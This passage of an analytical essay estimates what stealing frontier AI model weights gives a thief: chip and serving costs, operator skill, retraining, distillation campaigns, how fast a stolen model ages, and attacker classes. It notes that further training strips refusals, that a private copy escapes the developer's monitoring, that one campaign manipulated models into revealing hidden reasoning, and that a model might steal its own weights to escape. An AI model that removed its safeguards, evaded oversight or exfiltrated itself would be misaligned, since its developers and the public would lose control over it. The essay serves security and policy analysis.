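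Easy copying also changes what a thief can do after the theft. Japan would have needed hundreds of Shusuis to defend its cities, and each would have taken thousands of hours of work. Someone with stolen weights can make a thousand copies in an afternoon, although running them all at once would take a lot of chips. They can also give the file to an ally or post it online, and the developer cannot get it back. But Soviet factories learned how to make later aircraft by building the Tu-4, while a thief learns nothing about how to make the next model by copying a file.

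## Running the weights: hardware and serving skill

Someone who steals all of a model's weights and the right code still has to load the model onto chips and keep it running. The Shusui needed about two tonnes of propellant for every flight, and Japan would have struggled to make enough for a squadron. The closest equivalent for an AI model is computing hardware, which is expensive and does not come with the stolen files.

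### Chips compared with propellant

Chips are much easier to get than concentrated peroxide was. A Shusui burned its load of peroxide in a few minutes, but running a stolen model uses up only electricity and chip time. The chips last for years and can run a different model as soon as someone loads its weights.

Many companies now rent out AI chips by the hour, an option that did not exist for peroxide plants in 1944. A thief could rent some of these chips unless the company checks what its customers run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics. A state or company that already had chips for such work could move some of them to the stolen model.

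Very few countries could make an advanced AI chip. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Japan made some of its own peroxide, so a thief who could not buy, rent or smuggle chips would be worse off than Japan was.

The thief would also be competing with many other customers for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. If that continues, renting chips will get more expensive.

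### Fitting one copy into memory

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte. To run at a useful speed, all of it has to be in the chips' own fast memory. The Nvidia H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes, and a typical server has eight of them:

8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

So one server can barely hold one copy, with 128 gigabytes to spare. The model uses that space to store intermediate results for every token in its users' conversations, which avoids recomputing them. For Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Epoch AI estimates that these results take up about 280 megabytes for a short conversation of 8,000 tokens. At that size, the spare memory would hold about 450 conversations.

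The server would hold far fewer AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Each agent may have to keep 128,000 tokens in memory, which takes about 4.5 gigabytes. At that size, the server has room for at most 28 agents, and the real number would be lower because the serving software also needs memory.

Rounding each weight to 4 bits, as people did with LLaMA, shrinks the model to 500 gigabytes. That leaves 628 gigabytes, enough for about 140 agents. Halving the size of the weights makes room for five times as many agents, although rounding can make a model less accurate.

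The best models are probably larger than this. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) put that in the same range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 in *AgentX*, a set of tests by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. It does not fit on one server with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip with more memory than the H200. Its operators have to split it across several servers, which takes more skill and fast connections between the servers.

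Many criminal groups could afford to rent one server with eight H200s. At an assumed price of 4 dollars an hour for each chip, it would cost 32 dollars an hour, or about 280,000 dollars a year.

### Why it helps to have many users

The chips have to read the weights from memory again for each new token. One read can serve everyone waiting at that moment, so serving many users takes about as much reading as serving one.

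Epoch AI works this out for K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Suppose that *B* people each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back. The time in milliseconds is roughly:

*t* = the larger of (869 + 0.5*B*) and 1.5*B*

The 869 is the time needed to read the weights a thousand times, and the 0.5*B* is the time needed to read each user's stored results. The 1.5*B* is the time the chips spend calculating. The chips mostly wait for memory when there are few users and are busy calculating when there are many.

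| Users at once | Time for everyone to get 1,000 tokens | Total output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 tokens |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 tokens |
| 2,000 | 3 seconds | 667,000 tokens |

A rack with 870 users produces about six times as much as a rack with 100, for about the same rent. The formula does not hold below about 100 users, because K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so the chips have far less to read when there are few users. Even so, a rack with one user would produce at most about a twentieth as much as a full one. This is why Banerjee doubts that a state could profit from selling access to a stolen model. But a thief could use the chips just as efficiently without customers, by running hundreds of its own agents at once.

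The table shows what the chips could do with perfect software. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real test runs of K2.5, an earlier model that seems to have the same basic design. In those runs the chips reached about 65 per cent of their rated calculating speed and only 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. After allowing for this, and for the common technique of using a small model to guess several tokens ahead, Epoch AI estimated that a rack could produce about 400,000 tokens a second. That would serve about 11,000 users at 35 tokens a second each, which is about the slowest speed most people find acceptable.

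Moonshot charged 4 dollars per million output tokens for K2.6. Nevo's figure from 2024 works out at under 5 dollars per million, so the price per token has hardly changed. But agents use far more tokens than people chatting. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second all year produces 1.1 billion tokens, which would cost about 4,400 dollars at K2.6's price. For K3, Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, lists 15 dollars per million tokens and 43 tokens a second, which comes to about 20,000 dollars a year. Both yearly figures leave out the charge for the text the agent reads.

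A thief with 78 million dollars, the estimated cost of training GPT-4, could therefore run about 18,000 agents for a year at K2.6's price, or fewer than 4,000 at K3's. Newer models probably cost much more to train, so running them looks cheaper by comparison. Even so, Nevo's phrase "small potatoes" fits the cost of running a few agents but not tens of thousands.

### Ten thousand agents

Quilici and colleagues replayed 393 recorded sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code to measure how many agents a server can handle. They ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, on several kinds of chip. Eight B300s, Nvidia's higher-memory version of the B200, handled 384 sessions at once and still had 91 per cent of the stored results they needed in fast memory. With eight B200s and 196 sessions, the figure was 73 per cent. H200s could run the model for only a few sessions.

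At those rates, 10,000 agents would need about 26 servers with B300s or 51 with B200s, which is 208 or 408 chips.

Epoch AI's figures for long requests imply that far more chips would be needed. Epoch estimated that about 48,000 racks of Nvidia's newest chips could produce 500 million tokens a second, or about 10,400 per rack. At 35 tokens a second per agent, each rack could run about 300 agents, so 10,000 agents would need 34 racks, or over 2,400 chips.

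The gap exists mainly because Epoch AI assumed that every agent writes continuously and that the model processes every request from scratch. Real agents pause while their tools run, and most of what they read is text the model has already processed, so Quilici and colleagues' figures are closer to normal use, though each agent gets slower as the server fills up. At $4 per chip per hour, the cost would range from about $7 million to $86 million a year, and the newest chips would probably cost more. A rich state or a large company could pay that, but most criminals could not.

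The world has plenty of capacity for this. Epoch AI estimates that the racks Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could have run about 14 million such agents, so 10,000 would have taken less than a tenth of one per cent. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing power had grown 2.6 times. Newer chips account for much of the difference. A thief who could get only old chips would miss most of that improvement.

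### The same weights in different hands

Even with plenty of propellant, Japan could still have lost aircraft to a badly placed tank outlet. Similarly, a thief with enough chips can still run a model badly. Many companies run the same open-weight models for paying customers, so comparing their services can show how much the operator matters.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Within days Artificial Analysis had tested it at 11 companies on a 30-question mathematics competition, repeating the test 32 times at each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the typical scores on 15 August and again on 20 August:

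| Provider | 15 August | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies, including Cerebras and Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | Not tested | 83.3% |

The table leaves out CompactifAI, which scored 36.7 per cent, because it sells compressed models and so was not running the same weights.

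Microsoft scored low because it was using an old version of vLLM, a free serving program. OpenAI's model lets users choose how long it should reason before answering, but the old version ignored that choice and always used "medium". Microsoft had fixed the problem by the time Willison wrote about it. Amazon's score was still low five days later, although the drop is only one question out of 30 and may mean nothing.

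The effect can be larger on other tests. Durner, a blogger who ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b, found differences of 10 percentage points or more between two combinations of chip and software.

Moonshot found similar problems with its own models and started checking the companies that run them. The check covers tool calling, where the model writes a request in a fixed format and other software carries it out, for example by searching the web. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the check for outside testers, sends 2,000 prompts, half of Moonshot's full set, to a company's service and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. One score measures how often both services decide to use a tool in the same situations, and another measures how many of the requests follow the required format.

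In November 2025, Moonshot's service made 1,958 tool requests with its Kimi K2 Thinking model, according to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*. The copy run by Fireworks, a well-regarded provider, made 1,703, or 13 per cent fewer. All of Fireworks's requests were in the right format, so a test that looked only for errors would have missed the difference. Some variation is normal because the software picks tokens partly at random, but a faster version of Moonshot's service differed by only about 1 per cent.

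Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with K2.6 in April 2026, describes widespread gaps between its official service and those of other companies. Many of the odd results came from wrong settings for how randomly the software picks the next token, and another cause was an outdated chat format, but the weights were fine. The weights were also fine in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an account of fixing K2's tool calling, which recommends downloading a version of the model with a corrected format file.

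Moonshot now publishes a set of tests, including long mathematics problems that expose memory faults short questions miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers. The company writes that the weights are open and "the knowledge to run them correctly must be too."

Some gaps last much longer than a few days. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) compared providers' copies of several models with copies it ran itself, following the developers' instructions. A year after the release of gpt-oss-120b, some providers still scored 22 per cent on a tool-calling test where Artificial Analysis's copy scored 37 per cent. Some providers of GLM-5.2 cut answers off so early that their scores on a science test fell by half or more. But most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Artificial Analysis's copy.

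Providers sometimes fall short because they are saving money, not because they lack skill. They often round the weights or limit the length of answers, and a customer may not notice. A thief who wanted the model at its best could avoid those shortcuts by paying for more chips.

The thief would have less help than these companies, though. OpenAI and Moonshot publish tests and instructions because they want others to run their models well. If the developer has not released the model, the thief would also have no public service to compare the copy with, and might mistake a fault in the software for a weakness in the model.

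### Faults at the model's own developer

Even the company that made a model can run it badly for weeks. In August and September 2025 Anthropic had three overlapping faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that Claude runs on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. InfoQ (2025) summarises the faults:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for inputs of a different length. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
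- A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted some answers from three models, beginning on 25 August.
- A fault in the program that translates code for Google's chips affected the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens.

Each fault had different symptoms on different chips, so users' complaints did not reveal a single cause. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September staff added another model to the list of those affected. According to FAUN.dev, a news site for developers, Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting on 2 September but did not finish correcting the routing on Amazon's cloud service until 18 September.

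Anthropic had the weights, the code and the people who wrote it, and it still took weeks to find and fix everything. A thief would not necessarily do much worse, because several of the difficulties came from serving millions of people on three kinds of chip, with requests passing between many groups of servers. A thief with twenty servers of one kind would have far less to go wrong, and could also put up with some bad answers, whereas a company loses customers over them. In April 2026 Anthropic published another postmortem after complaints about Claude Code, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions.

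### AI agents as engineers

Japanese engineers spent about a year on the Toku-Ro.2 engine, mostly learning things that Walter's team already knew. A thief today can download much of the equivalent knowledge. The free serving programs vLLM and SGLang run most open-weight models, and people improve them constantly. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports that the best ways of running DeepSeek V4 Pro had been improving almost daily since the model's release.

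A model with an unusual design needs new code, and AI agents can increasingly write it. *ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 11 AI models eight hours to build complete serving software for three open-weight models. The AI models had no internet access and started with a simple program that worked but was slow. The researchers then replayed real programming sessions on the finished software and measured the value of the answers that arrived fast enough, per dollar spent on chips.

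Of the 33 attempts, 22 produced software that passed the checks, and 13 of those beat the better of vLLM and SGLang. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.40, against 1.62 for the best public program. The three models in the test were small enough to run on one or two cheap chips, so the test is weaker evidence about running a trillion-parameter model across several servers.

The results depended heavily on which model was used as the agent. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI passed all 18 of their attempts and beat the public software in 12. Five models from Chinese developers passed 4 of their 15 attempts and beat it in one. A thief who had to rely on weaker models would get much less help, at least for now.

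Some agents tested their software with short or separate requests, so they missed faults that appeared only with long conversations or overlapping requests. The Shusui's fuel system similarly gave no trouble until the aircraft climbed steeply with half-empty tanks. But restarting a crashed server takes minutes and costs almost nothing, so software engineers can recover from many more failures than Japan's engine builders could.

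There is some evidence for larger models too. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) used separate AI agents to plan the work, write code, check the answers and measure the speed. On a small model that engineers had already tuned heavily, the agents took 60 rounds to match vLLM. They did better with a 397-billion-parameter model on four chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Their first version produced 12.8 tokens a second. The final one delivered about 2,240 within the time limits, 2.3 times as many as a version of SGLang that the researchers had adapted and tuned.

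The agents also got a model called Show-o2, which vLLM does not support, to run about six times faster on a laptop. A thief with an unusual model would be in a similar position. However, Kamahori and colleagues gave the agents a slow but correct program to compare against and a test of whether the answers were right. A thief who stole the developer's code would have such a program, and would either have the test or could easily make it. One who stole only the weights would first have to get the model working.

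A much bigger software job gives an idea of the cost. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Bun had 535,496 lines of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) estimates that translating it by hand would take a small team a full year. The agents took 11 days, with up to 64 working at once. Willison puts the cost at about $165,000 at public prices.

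Sumner had large advantages. The agents had the original program to copy and a set of tests with about a million checks, and Sumner knew the program well enough to notice when they were going wrong. Early on, several agents began undoing one another's work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which made the model and has an interest in its success. Still, moving stolen serving code from Google's chips to Nvidia's would be a similar job, and probably a smaller one.

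Skill in running models is therefore a weak and shrinking barrier. A competent group with the code, enough chips and a good AI agent could probably get a conventional model running well in days or weeks. The number of chips will limit thieves for longer, because agents can make better use of hardware but cannot produce it.

The stolen model could also do some of this work itself, whereas Japan could not have used a badly running rocket engine to design a better one. Once a leading model runs, even slowly, the thief can ask it to write faster software for the thief's chips. Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that this would help most with the best models, which are also the ones most worth stealing.

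## Adapting a stolen model and building the next one

Once a stolen model runs well, the thief can answer questions with it about as well as the developer could on the day of release. The developer can also use the model for long, difficult jobs, change how it behaves, and build a better one. The weights are enough to change the model's behavior, but they help much less with building a better model.

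### Agent software

A language model on its own only produces text. Agent software carries out the tool requests in that text and returns the results to the model until the task is finished. Programmers also have to choose how to word the model's instructions and what to cut when the conversation gets too long.

These choices can matter as much as a new model. In December 2025 researchers at Princeton University reported Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The model solved 42 per cent of the tasks with the university's own agent software and 78 per cent with Anthropic's Claude Code. Checking the answers by hand raised the Claude Code score to 95 per cent, because the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers.

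The older Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, scored lower with Claude Code (42 per cent) than with the university's software (51 per cent). The difference is only four tasks and may be chance, but it suggests that the best software for one model is not always the best for another, so a thief might have to try several programs.

Lacking the developer's agent software is probably a small obstacle for a thief, because good agent software can be very simple. In 2025, Princeton and Stanford researchers used mini-SWE-agent, a program of roughly 100 lines, to get Claude Sonnet 4 to fix about 65 per cent of the real software bugs in a well-known test. Anthropic reported about 73 per cent for the same model. A thief could download a program like mini-SWE-agent in seconds and improve it later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count agent software among a developer's valuable insights, but they also warn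 that it is cheap enough for small teams to use on public models; using it on a stolen model would cost no more.

### Retraining and refusals

Someone who has the weights can also keep training the model, for example to write better Farsi, learn the contents of a ministry's archive or follow different rules.

Small models are cheap to change. Meta built LLaMA to continue a piece of text. In March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced it, researchers at Stanford University spent less than 600 dollars turning the smallest version into Alpaca, which followed instructions like a chatbot. They did this by training it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers.

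A frontier model costs much more. A common way of training every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory for each one, because the software also has to store the latest correction and a running record of earlier ones. A model with a trillion weights would need:

1 trillion × 16 bytes = 16 terabytes

That is the memory of about 114 H200 chips, or 15 servers, while running the model takes one server. Methods that change only a small part of the model need far less memory. Either approach costs very little compared with training the model from scratch.

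Further training often removes a model's refusals. Models learn to turn down some requests through training that adjusts the same weights that hold everything else, and further training can adjust those weights again. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested models from Meta and OpenAI and found that further training weakened their refusals even when the new examples were harmless. A thief could therefore weaken a stolen model's refusals by accident as well as on purpose.

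A thief running a private copy would avoid the developer's other defences, which don't come with the file. Companies run separate programs that check requests and answers, and they close the accounts of customers who misuse a model.

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on hazardous biology before training a small model. The resulting gaps in its knowledge survived retraining much better than refusals usually do. However, the model could still use the missing information when somebody put it in the prompt, and a much more capable model might work some of it out. For most of today's models, it is safest to assume that a determined thief would get a copy that refuses very little.

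Retraining is less useful for improving a model's performance on hard tasks. The thief would need good examples, or problems with answers that a program can check, and clumsy training can damage the model's existing skills. But a thief who damages one copy can start again from the original file.

### Why weights reveal so little about how to make them

Developing a model involves a long search for training settings that work, and the weights reflect only the final choices. Suppose a developer tries fifty mixtures of web pages, textbooks and code on small models, then trains a large model on the best one. That mixture affects every weight in the large model, but the weights file doesn't list it and contains nothing about the other forty-nine. An engineer planning the next model would want to know which changes helped, by how much, and whether they still helped at a larger scale.

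Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights like these by whether developers use them to train the basic model, improve it afterwards, or run it. They mention in a footnote that weights can reveal some of the insights used to create them, but they don't list which. The table gives a rough idea of which ones.

| Insight | What the weights show |
|---|---|
| Design of the model | Most of it, though some settings are only in the code |
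| Choice and cleaning of training data | Very little, apart from passages the model has memorised |
| How to train a large model without failures | Almost nothing |
| Methods for improving the trained model | The results, and the style of reasoning they produced, but few of the steps |
| Ways of running it cheaply | A little, such as how far the developer rounded the weights |

Banerjee suggests that a stolen model could reveal more if its developer had trained it on internal documents, because a thief might be able to get trade secrets by asking for them. A reader replied that current models probably have not seen such documents and might not repeat them accurately. Even if a model answered, the thief would have trouble telling real secrets from plausible inventions, and might have to test each answer with an expensive experiment.

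Insights exist in code, documents and people's memories, so a company cannot protect them just by securing its code. Outsiders can also guess some insights from how a model behaves or how fast it answers. In May 2025 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who judged that even the least capable attackers had a good chance of getting insights through people, such as by approaching employees.

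Stealing an insight can be worth more than stealing a model because the thief can reuse the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained towards the ones they prefer. Anyone who stole this method before it was published could have improved every model they trained afterwards, though the theft would not have given them a working model.

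Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace continued, someone two years behind on methods would need about 2^(24/8) = 8 times as much computing power to match the leader. That pace is an average over many improvements, so stealing one of them would usually close only a small part of the gap.

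Developers seem to think this information is valuable. METR, a research group that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential material from the published findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A company can have other reasons for keeping evidence private, but this one is consistent with how insights spread, since a reader can benefit from learning which of Anthropic's projects worked without having its code.

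### The documents Linwei Ding took

The best-documented theft of AI know-how involved no model weights, as far as the charges show. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another.

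The pages were about how to build and run the data centres that train and serve large models. They covered:

- Google's own AI chips, and its systems built around graphics chips
- the software that lets the chips communicate and makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer
- a network card that moves data quickly between machines

Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The Justice Department does not mention in its account that he built one. The two thousand pages he took would have saved a capable team many mistakes, but the team would also have needed chips, money and engineers who had worked on such systems. Ding had worked at Google for years, so he may have been able to fill some gaps from memory. That gave him an advantage over Mitsubishi's engineers, who had only a manual and what Iwaya remembered.

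In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding is appealing. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

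According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If so, it is worrying that one employee still managed to copy documents for almost a year. A professional spy service could presumably do better. The case is weaker evidence of how much the documents were worth, since it ended before anyone had seriously tested them.

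### Distillation on a large scale

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing a file or recruiting an employee. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies mostly wanted examples of programming, tool use and reasoning.

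In September Anthropic described five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges, about twelve times the February total. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million of these to Alibaba. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

That month, the NSA, CISA and FBI also published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six firms and describes distillation as the core of how they develop models, saving them time and money. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

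China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, objected that distillation is common throughout the industry, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a normal technique and uses it on its own models, but it accuses the companies of using false accounts and breaking its terms of service.

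Anthropic can tell who sent requests, or at least make a good guess, from payment details and technical traces, but it is much harder to know how the answers affected another company's model. The agencies' advisory is also careless in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was out by then. The campaigns probably happened on a large scale, but the claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development needs better evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's share of that development.

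Modern models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies hide this text partly because it makes good training material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first seen in early July 2026, that manipulated its models into reproducing the hidden reasoning. The operators did not break into OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked the campaign to Moonshot.

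A thief with the weights would not need such tricks. The stolen model would produce its reasoning in full on the thief's own chips, along with the exact probability it gave to every possible next token. No one could close the thief's accounts or notice an unusual number of requests. Stolen weights are an excellent source of training data for another model, which may be their greatest value to a company trying to catch up. But a model that learns only by imitation will usually stay close to or below the level of the model it copies, so the company would need its own methods to go further.

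Distillation has one advantage over theft, because the copier can switch to a newer model while a stolen file never gets an update. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

### How fast a stolen model ages

METR also measures how long a task AI models can handle. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a model handles tasks of length *L* when a thief steals it, the best models *t* months later handle tasks of length:

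*L* × 2^(*t*/3.6)

After a year, that is 2^(12/3.6), or about 10 times *L*. The best public models in November could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. If a thief had stolen one then and the trend continued, the comparison would look like this:

| Months after the theft | Stolen model | Best models | Stolen model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | 27 hours | 100% |
| 3 | 27 hours | 48 hours | 56% |
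| 6 | 27 hours | 86 hours | 31% |
| 12 | 27 hours | 270 hours | 10% |
| 24 | 27 hours | 2,700 hours | 1% |

The last row is a guess, because 2,700 hours is more than a year of full-time work and nobody has tested a model on tasks that long. But the table shows that a thief who needed a month to get the model running would lose about 18 per cent of its standing against the best models.

Models used to fall behind more slowly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, notes that METR had earlier estimated that the length of tasks the best models could manage doubled every seven months. At that rate, a year-old model would still have managed tasks about 30 per cent as long as the best models could. The post predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

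The calculation seems to hold under reasonable changes to METR's analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, which would put a year-old model at between an eighth and a thirteenth of the best models' task length. The task lengths were much less certain and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters less here, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when one model's task length is divided by another's.

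A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in practice and 41 times what Google's managed. How fast a stolen model becomes outdated depends on the growth in task length rather than the size of that gap, but Naam also finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, a stolen model will stay competitive in everyday office work for longer than the table suggests.

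The figure of one-tenth does not mean that the stolen model gets worse. A copy that can do 27 hours of programming when the thief takes it can still do so two years later. It may improve if the thief gives it better agent software, retrains it or runs it on more chips.

How much ageing matters therefore depends on what the thief wants to do. A company selling access to the stolen model would lose its customers to newer models. A criminal group using it to break into computers would face defenders with newer models, though many organisations are slow to fix known flaws. But if the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the release of a better model next year would not make the old one any safer. Defences such as vaccines and disease monitoring might improve in the meantime, but far more slowly than AI.

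Open-weight models also limit how long a theft gives an advantage. If they were six months behind the best models, anybody could download something as good as the stolen model after about six months. Banerjee uses a similar argument to doubt that other states would pay much for stolen weights. This is a good reason to expect low prices, but it doesn't make misuse less worrying, because more people would have the same dangerous ability.

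### Help with research

The stolen model could also help to build its own successor. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

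At that speed, a year of research takes about seven months. The stolen model would speed up a rival, but not enough to overtake the developer, which has the same model and will soon have a better one. If both worked 1.7 times as fast, a rival that started a year's worth of research behind would stay that far behind. Without AI help, it would fall behind by another 0.7 years' worth of research every year. In practice, the rival would already be using public models, so the stolen model would make up only part of that difference.

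The rival also might not get the full 1.7 times. Anthropic's researchers have many chips for experiments, tools built around their models, and records of what they have already tried, and the rival may lack these. The stolen model could suggest a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the rival would still have to run them.

An unreleased model would be more valuable to steal. Banerjee imagines one that makes research five times as fast, so a year's work takes less than two and a half months. A thief might then gain several months on competitors that had only public models. The developer could stay ahead by using the model too, but it might choose to go slowly while it checked that the model was safe, and a thief might not slow down for such checks.

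Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will be able to replace all of a leading company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, anyone who stole such a model's weights would also gain the equivalent of a research staff, and the difference between having a model and knowing how to build one would shrink. The thieves might be able to use the model to rediscover many of the insights missing from the stolen file. They would still need chips to test those insights, and each experiment would take as long to run as it did for the original developer.

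## What different thieves would gain and which safeguards follow

A criminal group, a software company and a government could steal the same model weights and gain very different things, depending on what each wants to do and which complements it already has.

### Who might steal a model

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by how much they can put into a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes, with these definitions:

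| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies or an insider | Ten professionals for several months; an insider has less money but more access | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | State-backed group on a routine operation | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million |
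| OC5 | One of the strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion |

The classes measure how good an attacker is at stealing, which is a poor guide to how well it could use the model. An employee with access to the weights may have no chips, and a company with thousands of chips may not know how to break into a network. If one capable thief puts the file online, a hobbyist can download it.

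Banerjee lists seven reasons for stealing weights:

- to remove the model's safeguards and misuse it
- to use a model that the developer has not released yet
- to sell the file to another state
- to sell access to the public
- to learn how the developer made the model
- to publish the file out of a belief that AI should be open
- to escape, if the thief is the model itself

Another possible motive is fun, as the subtitle of Banerjee's post, "for the lawlz", suggests. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hacking for fun is surprisingly common among less capable attackers.

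### A small criminal group

Criminals mostly want money. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse it describes involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Anthropic chose the most notable cases from its own service, so the sample isn't representative, but the cases suggest that ordinary fraud doesn't require a stolen frontier model. A thief would gain more from uses that the developer tries to block, such as breaking into computers or making weapons.

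An OC3 group could afford to run a model it stole. If it spent half of a million-dollar budget on the theft, it could use the rest to rent a server with eight H200 chips for nearly two years. The largest models need several servers, so for those the money would last less than a year.

Each answer would be about as good as the developer's, but the group could run only dozens of agents, perhaps a hundred or so, while the developer serves millions of people. That would still be a big gain for a ransomware gang, because agents, unlike its human programmers, don't need to sleep.

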